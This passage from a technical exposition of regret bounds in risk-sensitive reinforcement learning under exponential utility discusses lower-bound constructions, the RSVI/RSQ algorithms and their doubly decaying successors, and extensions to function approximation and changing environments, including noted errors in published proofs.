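For β = 0.5, H = 10 and 10,000 episodes, the argument, computed with exact values, gives a regret of at least 190. The same argument for a risk-neutral learner, with p = 1/2, gives about 80.

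### Bringing in states and actions

The problem has only two actions and three states, so it cannot be used to show how regret grows with S and A. For β > 0, Liang and Luo adapt a risk-neutral family of hard problems by Domingues and colleagues, in which the learner must find the one combination of step, tree leaf and action that is slightly more likely to lead to the good state. They lower the chance of reaching the good state from about one half to ¼ exp(−βH'), where H' is the number of steps on which the good state gives a reward.

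The learner must now spread its K episodes over about HSA combinations, so it plays each about K/(HSA) times. The gap it cannot detect grows from √(p/K) to √(pHSA/K), and the regret becomes of order exp(βH'/2) √(HSAK)/β, with no logarithmic factor. The proof compares each problem with a reference problem that has no special combination, applies Pinsker's inequality and averages over all positions of the special combination.

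The cost of this construction is a smaller exponent. Waiting takes up to a third of the episode and the tree may take another third, which leaves at least H/3 steps that pay. Liang and Luo's theorem accordingly gives an expected regret of at least order

((exp(βH/6) − 1)/β) · √(HSAK)

once K exceeds about exp(βH')HSA. As β → 0, this becomes √(H³SAK), the risk-neutral minimax rate, which the two-action bound cannot recover.

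Liang and Luo leave the case of negative β open. Reversing the returns settles the two-action case but does not help here, because it turns one slightly better combination, which a learner has to find, into one slightly worse combination, which a learner can avoid without finding it.

Xu, Gao and He handle this case in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*. In their version, every combination fails with a small probability of order exp(−2|β|H/3), and the special one fails less often. They prove the bound for a family of risk measures in which a decision-maker with utility function u values a random income X at the largest possible λ + E[u(X − λ)]. The number λ is the amount the decision-maker consumes now, in advance of the income. The exponential utility gives the entropic measure, and for β < 0 the regret is then at least of order

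((exp(|β|H/3) − 1)/|β|) · √(HSAK).

Xu, Gao and He get an exponent twice that of Liang and Luo because at least 2H/3 steps can give reward, not because of the sign of β. They let the learner wait for only a sixth of the episode and assume that the tree takes at most another sixth. Their choice of failure probability weakens the bound near β = 0, where the constant in front shrinks like √|β|. Their general theorem still recovers the risk-neutral rate if success and failure are equally likely.

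The table gives the size of each bound as a multiple of √K, for |β| = 0.5, 10 states and 2 actions, leaving out constants and the logarithm of the 2020 theorem:

| Construction | Sign of β | H = 20 | H = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions | either | 295 | 6.5 million |
| Waiting and tree, Liang and Luo's proportions | positive | 172 | 10,200 |
| Waiting and tree, Xu, Gao and He's proportions | negative | 1,080 | 1.5 million |

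These lower bounds all concern the worst case over tabular MDPs, so the largest one applies for each sign of β. At long horizons, the two-action bound is the largest, even though it does not depend on S or A, because its larger exponent eventually outweighs any factor of √(HSA).

The two advantages are compatible. If waiting and the tree take up less of the episode, the exponent approaches |β|H/2 and the factor √(HSAK) remains, with a smaller constant because there are fewer waiting steps to search. In 2026 Essakine and Vernade adapted the construction in this way and stated the exponent as |β|G_max/2, where G_max is the maximum achievable return, which counts only the steps that give reward.

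## How did the first algorithms with regret bounds work?

In the same 2020 paper as the lower bound, Fei and colleagues gave the first two algorithms with proven regret of order √K under exponential utility, Risk-Sensitive Value Iteration (RSVI) and Risk-Sensitive Q-learning (RSQ). Both adapt a risk-neutral method by averaging exponentiated values instead of the values.

### RSVI line by line

RSVI starts with Q_h(s, a) = H − h + 1 for every state and action, which is the most reward the remaining steps could give. An entry keeps this value until the learner first visits it. Before each later episode, RSVI works backwards from step H to step 1 and recomputes every entry that has at least one visit:

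1. It averages the exponentiated outcomes of the N visits so far, w = (1/N) Σ exp(β(r_h(s, a) + V_{h+1}(s'))), where s' runs over the next states it observed.
2. It computes a bonus, b = c |exp(βH) − 1| √(S log(2SAT/δ)/N), where c is a constant and δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.
3. If β is positive, it adds the bonus and caps the result: G = min{w + b, exp(β(H − h + 1))}. If β is negative, it subtracts the bonus and applies a floor: G = max{w − b, exp(β(H − h + 1))}.
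4. It returns to units of reward through the logarithm, Q_h(s, a) = (1/β) log G, and sets V_h(s) to the largest Q_h(s, a).

It then plays the episode, always taking the action with the largest Q_h, and stores the transitions it observes.

The average in the first line estimates the right-hand side of the exponential Bellman equation. Fei and colleagues write it as a least-squares regression, but because each state-action pair has its own coefficient, the solution is the sample mean. Averaging over the observed next states is the same as weighting each possible next state by its observed frequency, so RSVI in effect plans with estimated transition probabilities, although Fei and colleagues call it model-free.

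As in the risk-neutral case, the bonus scales with the range of the quantity being averaged, which here is |exp(βH) − 1|. The bonus also includes an extra factor of √S because V_{h+1} depends on the same data as the average, so the proof needs an error bound that holds for every possible assignment of values to the S states at once.

### Why a risk-averse learner subtracts the bonus

In the earlier decision at β = −1, action a leads to a return of 2 or 0 and action b always gives 0.9. Suppose the learner has tried b so often that its bonus is negligible, so b's exponentiated value is 0.407. It has tried a four times and reached the good state twice. To keep the numbers simple, let the bonus for a be 0.2.

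| Treatment of the bonus for a | Exponentiated estimate | Estimated value of a |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.568 | 0.57 |
| Subtracted | 0.368 | 1.00 |
| Added | 0.768 | 0.26 |

Since β is negative, subtracting the bonus raises the estimated value of a above 0.9, so the learner tries a again. Further visits shrink the bonus. If a really reaches the good state half the time, the estimate falls to 0.66 once the bonus is down to 0.05, and the learner goes back to b.

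Adding the bonus would make the learner abandon a after four tries, but those tries may have been unlucky. If a in fact reaches the good state 90% of the time, its entropic value is 1.51, and a learner that sticks with b loses 0.61 in every episode. It would never correct the mistake, because it would collect no more data on a.

Fei and colleagues call this rule risk-sensitive optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner overestimates the entropic value of actions it has rarely tried, whether β is positive or negative.

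The floor in the third line ensures that the logarithm exists. With a bonus of 0.6, w − b would be −0.03, which has no logarithm. Three steps remain, including the current one, so the floor is exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 and the estimated value becomes 3. For positive β, the logarithm always exists, and the cap only keeps the estimate from exceeding the largest possible reward.

### How large the bonus is

Taking the logarithm changes how much the bonus raises an estimated value. For positive β, the logarithm's slope is at most 1 over the relevant range, so the bonus can raise the estimate by up to about (exp(βH) − 1)/β times the part of the bonus that shrinks as N grows. For negative β, the factor |exp(βH) − 1| is below 1, but the slope can be as large as exp(|β|H), so the limit is again about (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β| times the same shrinking part.

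At |β| = 0.5 and H = 10, this factor is 295, compared with 10 in a risk-neutral bonus. The risk-sensitive bonus therefore takes about 870 times as many visits to shrink to the same size.

RSVI also uses the same bonus multiplier at every step of the episode, although much less reward remains to be collected near the end. At the last step nothing random remains, so a single visit reveals an action's exact value, but RSVI still adds the full bonus. Suppose β = 0.5, H = 10, S = 10, A = 4, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, and the learner plays 80,000 episodes. At step 10 the exponentiated value lies between 1 and 1.65, and the bonus alone exceeds the width of that range until an action has about 11 million visits. Every action's estimated reward therefore stays at the maximum of 1, regardless of its actual reward. By the same calculation, all estimates at steps 7, 8 and 9 also stay at their caps throughout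 the run, so RSVI makes the last four of its ten choices in each episode without using its data.

A smaller constant would help, but the theorem only establishes that a suitable c exists. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Fei and colleagues asked how to choose c when implementing the algorithms. All three reviewers noted in some form that the paper has no experiments.

### RSQ and its learning rate

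RSQ does without the stored history and the backward pass. After each transition it updates only the entry for the state and action it has just used. On the t-th visit it computes

w = (1 − α_t) exp(βQ_h(s, a)) + α_t exp(β(r_h(s, a) + V_{h+1}(s'))), with α_t = (H + 1)/(H + t).

It then adds α_t b_t if β is positive or subtracts it if β is negative, where b_t = c |exp(βH) − 1| √(H log(SAT/δ)/t). It applies the same cap or floor and the same logarithm as RSVI. Since α_1 = 1, the first visit replaces the starting value with the new sample, plus or minus the bonus.

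Jin and colleagues introduced this learning rate for risk-neutral Q-learning. A rate of 1/t would give every past visit equal weight, including early ones for which V_{h+1} was still a poor estimate. RSVI avoids this problem by recomputing its average with current values before each episode. RSQ cannot do that, so it gives older visits less weight. With H = 10, the first 50 of 100 visits receive less than 0.1% of the total weight.

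Discounting older visits makes the average noisier, because only about the most recent t/H visits have much influence. The bonus contains √H to account for this noise. It has no √S, because the proof compares the noisy average with the fixed optimal value function instead of one that depends on the data.

The learning rate also limits how far old errors spread. An error in V_{h+1} enters the estimate at step h through every later update of the same entry. Under Jin and colleagues' rate, the weights of one visit over all later updates add up to 1 + 1/H, which compounds to at most e over H steps. Under equal weighting, the sum keeps growing with the number of visits and compounds over H steps to a factor exponential in H, even for a risk-neutral learner.

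### The two regret bounds

With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of RSVI is at most

λ(|β|H²) · √(H³S²AT), where λ(u) = (exp(3u) − 1)/u.

For RSQ it is at most

λ(|β|H²) · √(H⁴SAT),

once T is large enough. Since T = KH, the square roots are √(H⁴S²AK) and √(H⁵SAK) in terms of episodes. RSQ has the smaller bound when the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

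For small u, exp(3u) is close to 1 + 3u, so λ tends to 3 as β → 0 and each bound reduces to its square-root term, up to a constant factor. RSVI's bound then matches the rate that Bai and Jin (2020) proved in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* for games between two players with opposed interests, when the second player has only one action. RSQ's bound matches the rate of the simpler of Jin and colleagues' two Q-learning algorithms. Compared with the risk-neutral minimax rate of √(H²SAT), RSVI's bound is larger by a factor of √(HS) and RSQ's by a factor of H.

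The factor λ dominates the regret bound when β is away from 0. At β = 0.5 and H = 10, the argument of λ is 50, and λ(50) is about 3 × 10⁶³.

### Where the squared horizon comes from

As for a risk-neutral learner, optimism means that the regret of episode k is at most V^k_1 − V^π_1, where V^k_1 is RSVI's estimate and π is the policy it plays. The gap at each step comes from the sampling error and bonus at that step and from the gap at the next step, which the Bellman equation passes backwards.

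In a risk-neutral problem the gap passes back unchanged, because the value of an action is its reward plus an average of next-state values. Under exponential utility it passes through an exponential, an average and a logarithm. Fei and colleagues replace the two curves by straight lines with the steepest slopes that the curves can have. For positive β these are

log x − log y ≤ x − y, when x ≥ y ≥ 1,

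exp(βx) − exp(βy) ≤ β exp(βH)(x − y), when H ≥ x ≥ y.

Applying the first to the logarithm and the second to the exponential gives

(1/β) log E[exp(βV^k_{h+1})] − (1/β) log E[exp(βV^π_{h+1})] ≤ exp(βH) · E[V^k_{h+1} − V^π_{h+1}].

For negative β the exponential is the flat curve, with slope at most |β|, and the logarithm is the steep one, with slope up to exp(|β|H). The result has the same factor. Hence, for either sign,

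gap at step h ≤ sampling error and bonus + exp(|β|H) × (expected gap at step h + 1).

Each step backwards multiplies the gap by exp(|β|H). Over H steps the factor is exp(|β|H) to the power H, which is exp(|β|H²).

The rest of the proof is close to the risk-neutral argument. Each visit contributes a bonus of order ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · √(S/N). Summing over the visits at all H steps gives (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β| times √(H²S²AK), again omitting logarithms. One lemma in the proof is false as printed. It states that a single exponentiated outcome gets closer to its mean as visits accumulate, but the outcome of a coin toss, for example, is as far from its mean on the thousandth visit as on the first. The proof uses the statement only for the average over visits, where it follows from a standard inequality for estimated probability distributions, so the theorem still holds.

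Bounding the exponential and the logarithm with straight lines gives a very loose result. Suppose β = 0.5, H = 10, and the next state is certain. If the learner overestimates that state's value by 1, it overestimates the current value by exactly 1, but the linearised bound allows an overestimate of exp(5), or about 148. The bound is loose because it multiplies the steepest slopes of the two functions, even though the exponential is steepest when the future value is H and the logarithm is steepest when it is 0.

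With random transitions, a single step can magnify an error, because a rare next state with a high value has a large weight in the entropic value. The error is magnified by the ratio of that state's tilted probability to its actual probability. For a fixed policy, these ratios multiply over an episode to exp(βR)/E[exp(βR)], the same ratio for the whole episode. This is at most exp(|β|H), so the magnification cannot reach full strength at every step. The linearised proof loses this limit. Essakine and Vernade make the related argument that linearising the logarithm can destroy the Bellman recursion and let errors compound over the horizon.

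A tighter bound on the remaining reward would not have been enough to fix the argument, because the exponent would still be quadratic in H. At step h + 1 the remaining reward is at most H − h, so exp(|β|(H − h)) can replace exp(|β|H) in the recursion. The product over all steps is then exp(|β|H(H − 1)/2), which only halves the exponent.

### What the bounds guarantee

The theorem for RSVI is weaker than what its proof establishes. The last line of the proof has the factor

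exp(|β|H²) · (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|,

and Fei and colleagues then round this up to obtain the single function λ. At β = 0.5 and H = 10 the rounding costs a factor of about 10⁴⁰. Liang and Luo quote the sharper form when they compare RSVI with later algorithms.

The table gives both versions as multiples of √K for |β| = 0.5, S = 10 and A = 4, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The second column gives the two-action lower bound from the previous section. The last column gives the number of episodes after which the sharper upper bound falls below the trivial bound KH.

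| H | Lower bound | RSVI, end of the proof | RSVI, theorem | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 260,000 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6 × 10⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 22 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10⁶⁶ | 9 × 10⁵⁰ |

At H = 10 the theorem as stated needs about 3 × 10¹³¹ episodes, so it is empty for any realistic K.

Small values of |β| avoid the problem only by removing most of the risk sensitivity. With a billion episodes and H = 10, the sharper bound is below KH only if |β| is less than about 0.05. At that value, the earlier coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth only 0.62 more than its mean. In their follow-up paper, Fei and colleagues consider |β| ≤ 1/H², which keeps exp(|β|H²) at most e, but reject it because it defeats the purpose of a risk-sensitive objective. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard bound on the exponential moments of a bounded variable, supports their objection.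 It implies that the entropic value differs from the expected return by at most |β|H²/8, so in that range the difference is at most an eighth of one step's maximum reward, regardless of episode length.

### Were the algorithms near-optimal?

In the abstract of their 2020 paper, Fei and colleagues describe the lower bound as "certifying the near-optimality of the proposed algorithms". They argue this on the grounds that the upper and lower bounds both grow like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and are exponential in |β| and H. One reviewer found the bounds "sufficiently tight" to discuss how regret depends on risk sensitivity.

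The claim is fair for the dependence on T, because with β and H fixed, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero at the best possible rate. Near β = 0, the regret bounds are also within a polynomial factor of the best possible. Fei and colleagues point out that regret bounds like these convert into bounds on the number of samples needed to find a good policy, and that no such sample bounds existed before for this objective, even for a learner with a simulator.

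The claim does not hold in any useful sense for the dependence on β and H. The lower bound has the exponent |β|H/2, while the upper bound has |β|(H² + H) at the end of the proof and 3|β|H² in the theorem. At H = 10, the two upper-bound exponents are 22 and 60 times the lower bound's. Both bounds are exponential, but they differ by an exponential factor. The lower bound therefore does not show that regret must grow exponentially in H².

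Fei and colleagues conceded this in a 2021 paper, which describes the gap as exponential and attributes it to both the linearised analysis and the oversized bonus. They estimated that a better analysis of the original bonus would by itself reduce the factor to about exp(2|β|H). At β = 0.5 and H = 10, that is about 22,000, whereas exp(|β|H²) alone is about 5 × 10²¹, so most of the 2020 bound came from the proof rather than from how RSVI learns.

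## How was the exponent cut from the squared horizon to the horizon?

The 2020 proof converts between values and exponentiated values at every step and can lose a factor of exp(|β|H) each time. In 2021, Fei and colleagues measured errors between exponentiated values throughout the episode and took the logarithm only once, at the first step. They also made the bonus smaller at later steps. These changes reduce the factor exp(|β|H²) in the regret bound to exp(|β|H).

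### Errors between exponentiated values

Take β > 0 first. Let V^k_h again be the learner's optimistic estimate in episode k, and V^π_h the true value of the policy it plays. Define the error at step h, in the state s_h that the learner reaches, as

δ_h = exp(βV^k_h(s_h)) − exp(βV^π_h(s_h)).

The exponential Bellman equation is linear in the exponentiated next-state values, so the error passes from one step to the previous one without any approximation of the exponential or the logarithm:

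δ_h ≤ exp(βr_h) · δ_{h+1} + 2b_h + m_h.

Here b_h is the bonus and m_h is sampling noise, which is zero on average. The noise equals the average error over all possible next states minus the error in the state the learner reached, with this difference multiplied by exp(βr_h).

Each step backwards now multiplies the error by exp(βr_h), rather than by exp(βH) as in the old recursion. The new factor is at most exp(β) because a reward is at most 1.

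Suppose β = 0.5 and H = 10, the next state is certain, its true value is 5, and the learner estimates it as 6. The exponentiated error is exp(3) − exp(2.5) = 7.9. If the current reward is 1, the recursion gives exp(0.5) × 7.9 = 13.0, which equals exp(3.5) − exp(3), the exact error for an estimate of 7 and a true value of 6. Under the old recursion, the value error of 1 could grow to exp(0.5 × 10) = 148.

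Applying the recursion from the last step to the first gives

δ_1 ≤ Σ_h exp(βD_h) · (2b_h + m_h), with D_h = r_1 + ... + r_{h−1}.

The weight on the bonus at step h is the exponential of D_h, the reward collected before that step. Since D_h is at most h − 1, the factors from a whole episode multiply to less than exp(βH), compared with exp(βH²) in the 2020 proof.

The learner's regret is in units of reward, so the proof must still take a logarithm. For β > 0 the exponentiated values are at least 1, where the logarithm has slope at most 1. Hence

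V^k_1 − V^π_1 ≤ δ_1/β.

This inequality can be very loose. If the error of 13.0 in the example occurred at the first step, the bound on the difference in value would be 26, although the true difference is 1. But the proof now incurs such a loss once per episode instead of at every step.

### A bonus that also shrinks with the step

The new recursion would not be enough with the old bonus. RSVI multiplies √(S/N) by exp(βH) − 1 at every step, leaving out logarithms and constants. In the unrolled sum, the bonus at the last step can have a weight of exp(β(H − 1)), which gives

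exp(β(H − 1)) · (exp(βH) − 1).

This is close to exp(2βH) when β is small and βH is large. Fei and colleagues therefore replaced the multiplier with exp(β(H − h + 1)) − 1. After weighting, it is at most

exp(β(h − 1)) · (exp(β(H − h + 1)) − 1) = exp(βH) − exp(β(h − 1)),

which never exceeds exp(βH) − 1. The weights grow towards the end of the episode, and the bonuses shrink fast enough to offset them. For β = 0.5 and H = 10:

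| Step | Largest weight | New multiplier | Weighted new multiplier | Weighted old multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 147 | 147 | 147 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 32 | 144 | 661 |
| 7 | 20 | 6.4 | 128 | 2,960 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.65 | 58 | 13,300 |

Over all ten steps the weighted multipliers add up to about 1,260 with the new bonus and 33,500 with the old one.

Fei and colleagues call the new bonus "doubly decaying" because it shrinks as the number of visits grows and as the step h increases. At step h, at most H − h + 1 reward remains, so the exponentiated value lies between 1 and exp(β(H − h + 1)). The new multiplier is the width of this range, so the bonus is still large enough to cover the error in an average of values from the range and keep the estimates optimistic.

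The change also lets the algorithm use its data sooner. In the earlier example with ten states, four actions and 80,000 episodes, RSVI's bonus at the last step exceeded the range of possible values until an action had about 11 million visits. With the same constants, the new bonus falls below that range after about 210 visits. This threshold is the same at every step because the bonus and the range shrink in proportion.

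A risk-neutral learner gains little from this kind of bonus. Lowering the multiplier from H at the first step to 1 at the last would only about halve the sum over the episode. Fei and colleagues note that a constant multiple of H is enough in the risk-neutral case.

Risk-neutral algorithms usually sharpen the bonus by basing it on v, the estimated variance of the next state's value. This bonus, often called a Bernstein bonus, is roughly √((H + v)/N). It depends on the transitions that the learner has observed, and it does not shrink in any fixed way over the episode. The doubly decaying multiplier depends only on β, H and the step, so the learner can compute it in advance.

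But the range of the exponentiated return can be much wider than its standard deviation. In the two-action problem from the lower bound, with β = 0.5 and H = 10, the worse action's exponentiated return has a range of 147 and a standard deviation of 12. The doubly decaying bonus allows for the full range in every problem, however rare the high outcome is.

### Risk aversion

For negative β, the larger value has the smaller exponential, so the proof reverses the order of subtraction:

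δ_h = exp(βV^π_h(s_h)) − exp(βV^k_h(s_h)).

The factor exp(βr_h) is now at most 1, so errors do not grow as they pass backwards. The exponential factor comes from the final logarithm instead, whose slope can reach exp(|β|H), so

V^k_1 − V^π_1 ≤ exp(|β|H) · δ_1/|β|.

The bonus multiplier is at most 1 − exp(−|β|H), and the product of the two factors is exp(|β|H) − 1, as for positive β.

The new bonus matters less here. Its multiplier, 1 − exp(−|β|(H − h + 1)), falls only from 0.99 to 0.39 over the episode when |β| = 0.5 and H = 10. With the old constant multiplier, 1 − exp(−|β|H), the same argument gives the same regret bound, because no weight exceeds 1. A constant bonus brings back exp(2|β|H) only when β > 0, which is the case Fei and colleagues use to explain the need for a decaying bonus.

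### RSVI2 and its regret

The first of the two new algorithms, RSVI2, is RSVI with the new bonus.

For β > 0, each weighted bonus is at most (exp(|β|H) − 1)√(S/N), leaving out logarithms and constants. Summing over all visits, as in the proof for RSVI, and dividing by |β| gives the theorem for RSVI2:

Regret(K) ≤ ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · √(H²S²AK),

with probability at least 1 − δ and up to constants and logarithmic factors. The negative case leads to the same expression.

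The sampling noise adds a smaller term, of order ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · √(HK). The printed proof gives 2H as a bound on each noise term, which is wrong when βH is large because the terms are differences between exponentials. The theorem still holds because the proof's next line uses a correct bound: each noise term multiplied by its weight is at most exp(βH) − 1 in absolute value.

As β → 0, the factor (exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β| tends to H, and the bound becomes √(H⁴S²AK). RSVI's bound has the same limit, so the new analysis changes the dependence on risk sensitivity but not the polynomial factors near β = 0.

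### Which bound holds for RSQ2?

The second algorithm, RSQ2, is RSQ with the same change. Its bonus on the t-th visit is proportional to |exp(β(H − h + 1)) − 1|√(H/t), and its learning rate is unchanged.

The printed pseudocode has a mistake for negative β. It starts every estimated value at 0, the lowest possible value, while the proof assumes a start at H − h + 1. Starting at 0 would defeat exploration, because the first action the learner tries in a state would get a positive estimate and keep looking better than the untried actions. An implementation should use the starting value from the proof.

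The theorem for RSQ2 also needs correcting. As printed, the bound is

((exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H)) · √(H³SAK).

As β → 0 this becomes √(H³SAK), the minimax rate for risk-neutral learning. That would be surprising for Q-learning with a range-based bonus, because the corresponding risk-neutral algorithm of Jin and colleagues has a bound of √(H⁴SAT), or √(H⁵SAK) in terms of episodes, which is larger by a factor of H. Even their variance-based version has a bound of √(H³SAT), or √(H⁴SAK). Yet Fei and colleagues state that their theorem recovers the known bound for Q-learning.

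The missing factor disappears in one line of the proof. The left side of an inequality adds up the weighted bonuses over all episodes and all H steps, but the right side counts only one step. For one step the total is

(exp(βH) − 1) · √(HSAK),

so for H steps it should be H times as large. The proof for RSVI2 includes this factor in the corresponding place.

Hu and Leung (2023), in *A Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bound for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, point out the slip in a footnote. They attribute it to an extra summation sign on the left and restate the theorem as

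((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · √(H²SAT) = ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · √(H³SAK).

As β → 0, this bound becomes √(H⁴SAT), the rate of Jin and colleagues' simpler algorithm. The conference version by Fei and colleagues, including its supplement, has the same theorem and the same slip as the preprint. The proof therefore supports the larger bound, as restated by Hu and Leung. The printed bound does not contradict any of the lower bounds above, but the proof does not establish it for RSQ2.

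### What the smaller exponent changes

The next table gives the new bounds as multiples of √K for |β| = 0.5, S = 10 and A = 4, leaving out constants and logarithms. It uses the corrected bound for RSQ2. The last two columns give the number of episodes after which each bound falls below the trivial bound KH, using the sharper form of the RSVI bound.

| H | RSVI2 | RSQ2 | Episodes needed, RSVI | Episodes needed, RSVI2 |
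|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 137 | 61 | 260,000 | 4,700 |
| 5 | 2,240 | 1,580 | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 200,000 |
| 10 | 59,000 | 59,000 | 9 × 10⁵⁰ | 35 million |

As with the 2020 algorithms, the Q-learning version has the smaller bound when H is less than S.

At H = 10, RSVI2's bound is informative for a number of episodes that a computer could simulate. With a billion episodes, it also covers much stronger risk preferences, up to about |β| = 0.7, compared with 0.05 for RSVI. At |β| = 0.7, the coin toss between 10 and 0 is worth 9.0 to a risk-seeking learner and 1.0 to a risk-averse one.

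For longer horizons, RSVI2 still needs an impractical number of episodes before its bound improves on KH, about 8 × 10¹¹ at H = 20 and |β| = 0.5.

Fei and colleagues describe the new bounds as "nearly optimal". This is a better description than it was in 2020, because the upper and lower exponents are now both proportional to |β|H. They still differ by a factor of two. The ratio between the exponential parts of the upper bound and the two-action lower bound is

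(exp(|β|H) − 1)/(exp(|β|H/2) − 1) = exp(|β|H/2) + 1,

which is 13 for H = 10 and 149 for H = 20 at |β| = 0.5. Hu and Leung trace the remaining excess to the inequality that replaces a difference in value by a difference in exponentials, and later work removed it.

### When the states do not fit in a table

When a problem has too many states to store a separate value for each, a learner can describe states and actions by numerical features and estimate values from those. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Fei, Yang and Wang (2021) gave one algorithm that uses a linear function of the features and another that allows general function classes. They proved the first sublinear regret bounds for the entropic objective in this setting, meaning that the average shortfall per episode tends to zero. They also found a trade-off between the generality of the function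 class and the efficiency of learning.

The paper says that existing algorithms suffer from improper regularisation and biased regression. Regularisation pulls estimates towards a fixed point, usually zero, to keep them stable when data are scarce. With exponentiated values, this can create a large error. In the tabular case, for example, ridge regression with penalty λ divides the sum of N outcomes by N + λ instead of N. With N = 100 and λ = 1, this lowers an exponentiated value by about 1%. After the logarithm and the division by β, the estimated value shifts by

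(1/β) log(100/101).

The shift grows in size as β shrinks, from −0.02 at β = 0.5 to −1 at β = 0.01 and −10 at β = 0.001. If the learner averaged ordinary values instead, the same penalty would change them by at most H/101.

The problem arises because a future reward of zero has an exponentiated value of 1, not 0. Regressing on exp(βV) − 1 would avoid it in this example, because the target would be close to βV for small β, and shrinking it by 1% would change the estimated value by about 1%. The linear algorithm by Fei, Yang and Wang corrects such biases through explicit transformations in the regression and in the backward pass, while their general algorithm corrects them implicitly.

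These algorithms predate the new error recursion. Their regret bounds still have the factor exp(|β|H²), according to the introduction of the paper on the exponential Bellman equation. *Provable Risk-Sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2024) extends this line of work to a broad class of risk measures applied to the total reward.

### When the environment changes

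Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, let rewards and transition probabilities change between episodes. They measure this change by a budget B. For each step and each pair of consecutive episodes, they add to B the largest change in any reward and the largest total change in any next-state distribution. For example, a single reward that jumps once from 0 to 1 adds 1 to B.

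The learner's regret in each episode is now how far its policy falls short of the best policy for that episode's environment. Old data can be misleading, so their simplest algorithms discard all data every W episodes and start again. One is RSQ2 with these restarts. Another estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them, using a similar doubly decaying bonus. Its estimated probabilities must sum to exactly 1, because a sum even slightly below 1 would cause the same error at small β that regularisation causes in regression.

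The best W balances two costs. Ignoring H, S, A and the exponential factor, each restart costs about √W in new learning, or K/√W in total. Between restarts, a change in the environment can harm up to W episodes, which costs about WB in total. These are equal when

W = (K/B)^(2/3),

and the regret is then of order K^(2/3)B^(1/3). With all factors included except logarithms, the bound for the algorithm that estimates transition probabilities is

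exp(|β|H) · S^(2/3)A^(1/3)H²K^(2/3)B^(1/3).

With 10 states, 4 actions, a million episodes and B = 1, its recommended restart period is about 74,000 episodes. The formula for W does not contain β. Ding and colleagues conclude that the designer can handle risk and changes in the environment separately when B is known.

Their lower bound suggests that this separation may come from a loose upper bound. For large K, they prove that some environment forces a regret of at least order

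((exp(2|β|H/3) − 1)/|β|) · S^(1/3)A^(1/3)K^(2/3)B^(1/3).

A rough calculation reproduces this exponent. Suppose the regret in a fixed environment had the exponent |β|H/2, as in the two-action lower bound. With restart period W, the regret from learning would then be proportional to exp(|β|H/2) · K/√W. A small change in the probability of a rare outcome can change the entropic value by up to exp(|β|H)/|β| times as much, so the regret from changes in the environment would be proportional to exp(|β|H) · WB. Balancing the two terms gives a restart period proportional to exp(−|β|H/3) and a total regret with the exponent 2|β|H/3. By this reasoning, a learner with the best possible exponent would have to restart more often the more sensitive it is to risk.

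If B is unknown, the learner must detect changes from its results. Ding and colleagues adapt a risk-neutral method by Wei and Luo (2021), which runs copies of a learning algorithm over periods of different lengths. They compare the learner's estimates with the observed values of exp(βR), whose average is an unbiased estimate of exp(βV^π). They test on the exponential scale because taking the logarithm of that average would give a biased estimate of V^π.

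For β > 0, the first test restarts the learner if its recent average of exp(βR) is well above the optimistic estimate. This should rarely happen in a fixed environment, so when it does, the best achievable value has probably risen. The second test restarts the learner if the average falls further below the estimate than the regret bound for a fixed environment allows. For β < 0, both comparisons are reversed. The adaptive version has nearly the same regret bound as the version that is given B, but its test thresholds depend on β.

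## What do model-based and distributional algorithms add?

RSVI2 and RSQ2 store only a single value for each state, action and step. A model-based algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them, and a distributional algorithm estimates the whole distribution of the return. Three papers applied these ideas to exponential utility between 2022 and 2024. None of them proved a smaller regret bound than RSVI2's, but they explained the exponential factor more clearly and covered other risk measures, and their algorithms had lower regret in small experiments.

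### How different are the two designs?

Fei and colleagues call RSVI and RSVI2 model-free, but both average over past visits, which amounts to planning with estimated transition probabilities. Liang and Luo therefore describe RSVI2 as effectively model-based.

Since the order of the visits does not matter, RSVI2 could keep counts instead of its full history. With 10 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 10, it would store 4,000 counts after 80,000 episodes instead of 800,000 transitions.

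RSQ and RSQ2 keep no record of past transitions, so they are model-free in a stronger sense. They store only about HSA values, or 400 in this example, and their regret bounds have an extra factor of √H where those of RSVI and RSVI2 have an extra √S.

### Planning with return distributions

Liang and Luo's algorithms work with the distribution of the reward still to come. Let ν_{h+1}(s') be this distribution from state s' onwards, when the learner acts optimally. The distribution for taking action a in state s is then

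η_h(s, a) = Σ P_h(s'|s, a) ν_{h+1}(s'), shifted up by r_h(s, a).

In the distributional Bellman equation, the planner mixes the return distributions of the next states according to the transition probabilities, adds the immediate reward to every outcome, and selects the action whose distribution has the largest entropic value.

In the earlier two-step decision at β = −1, action a gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability and action b always gives 0.9, so the planner keeps b's distribution. Suppose an action taken before this decision gives a reward of 0.5, then leads with equal probability to this decision or to a state with no further reward. That action's return distribution then has values of 1.4 and 0.5, each with probability one half.

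The planner selected b without accounting for the other half of the episodes, as the independence property allows. The entropic measure has this property because E[exp(βR)] under a mixture of distributions is the weighted average of its values under the component distributions.

### Two ways to make a distribution optimistic

Liang and Luo change the probabilities instead of adding a bonus to a value. With high probability, the absolute errors in the S estimated transition probabilities sum to at most c, where c is about √(2S/N) with a logarithmic factor inside the root.

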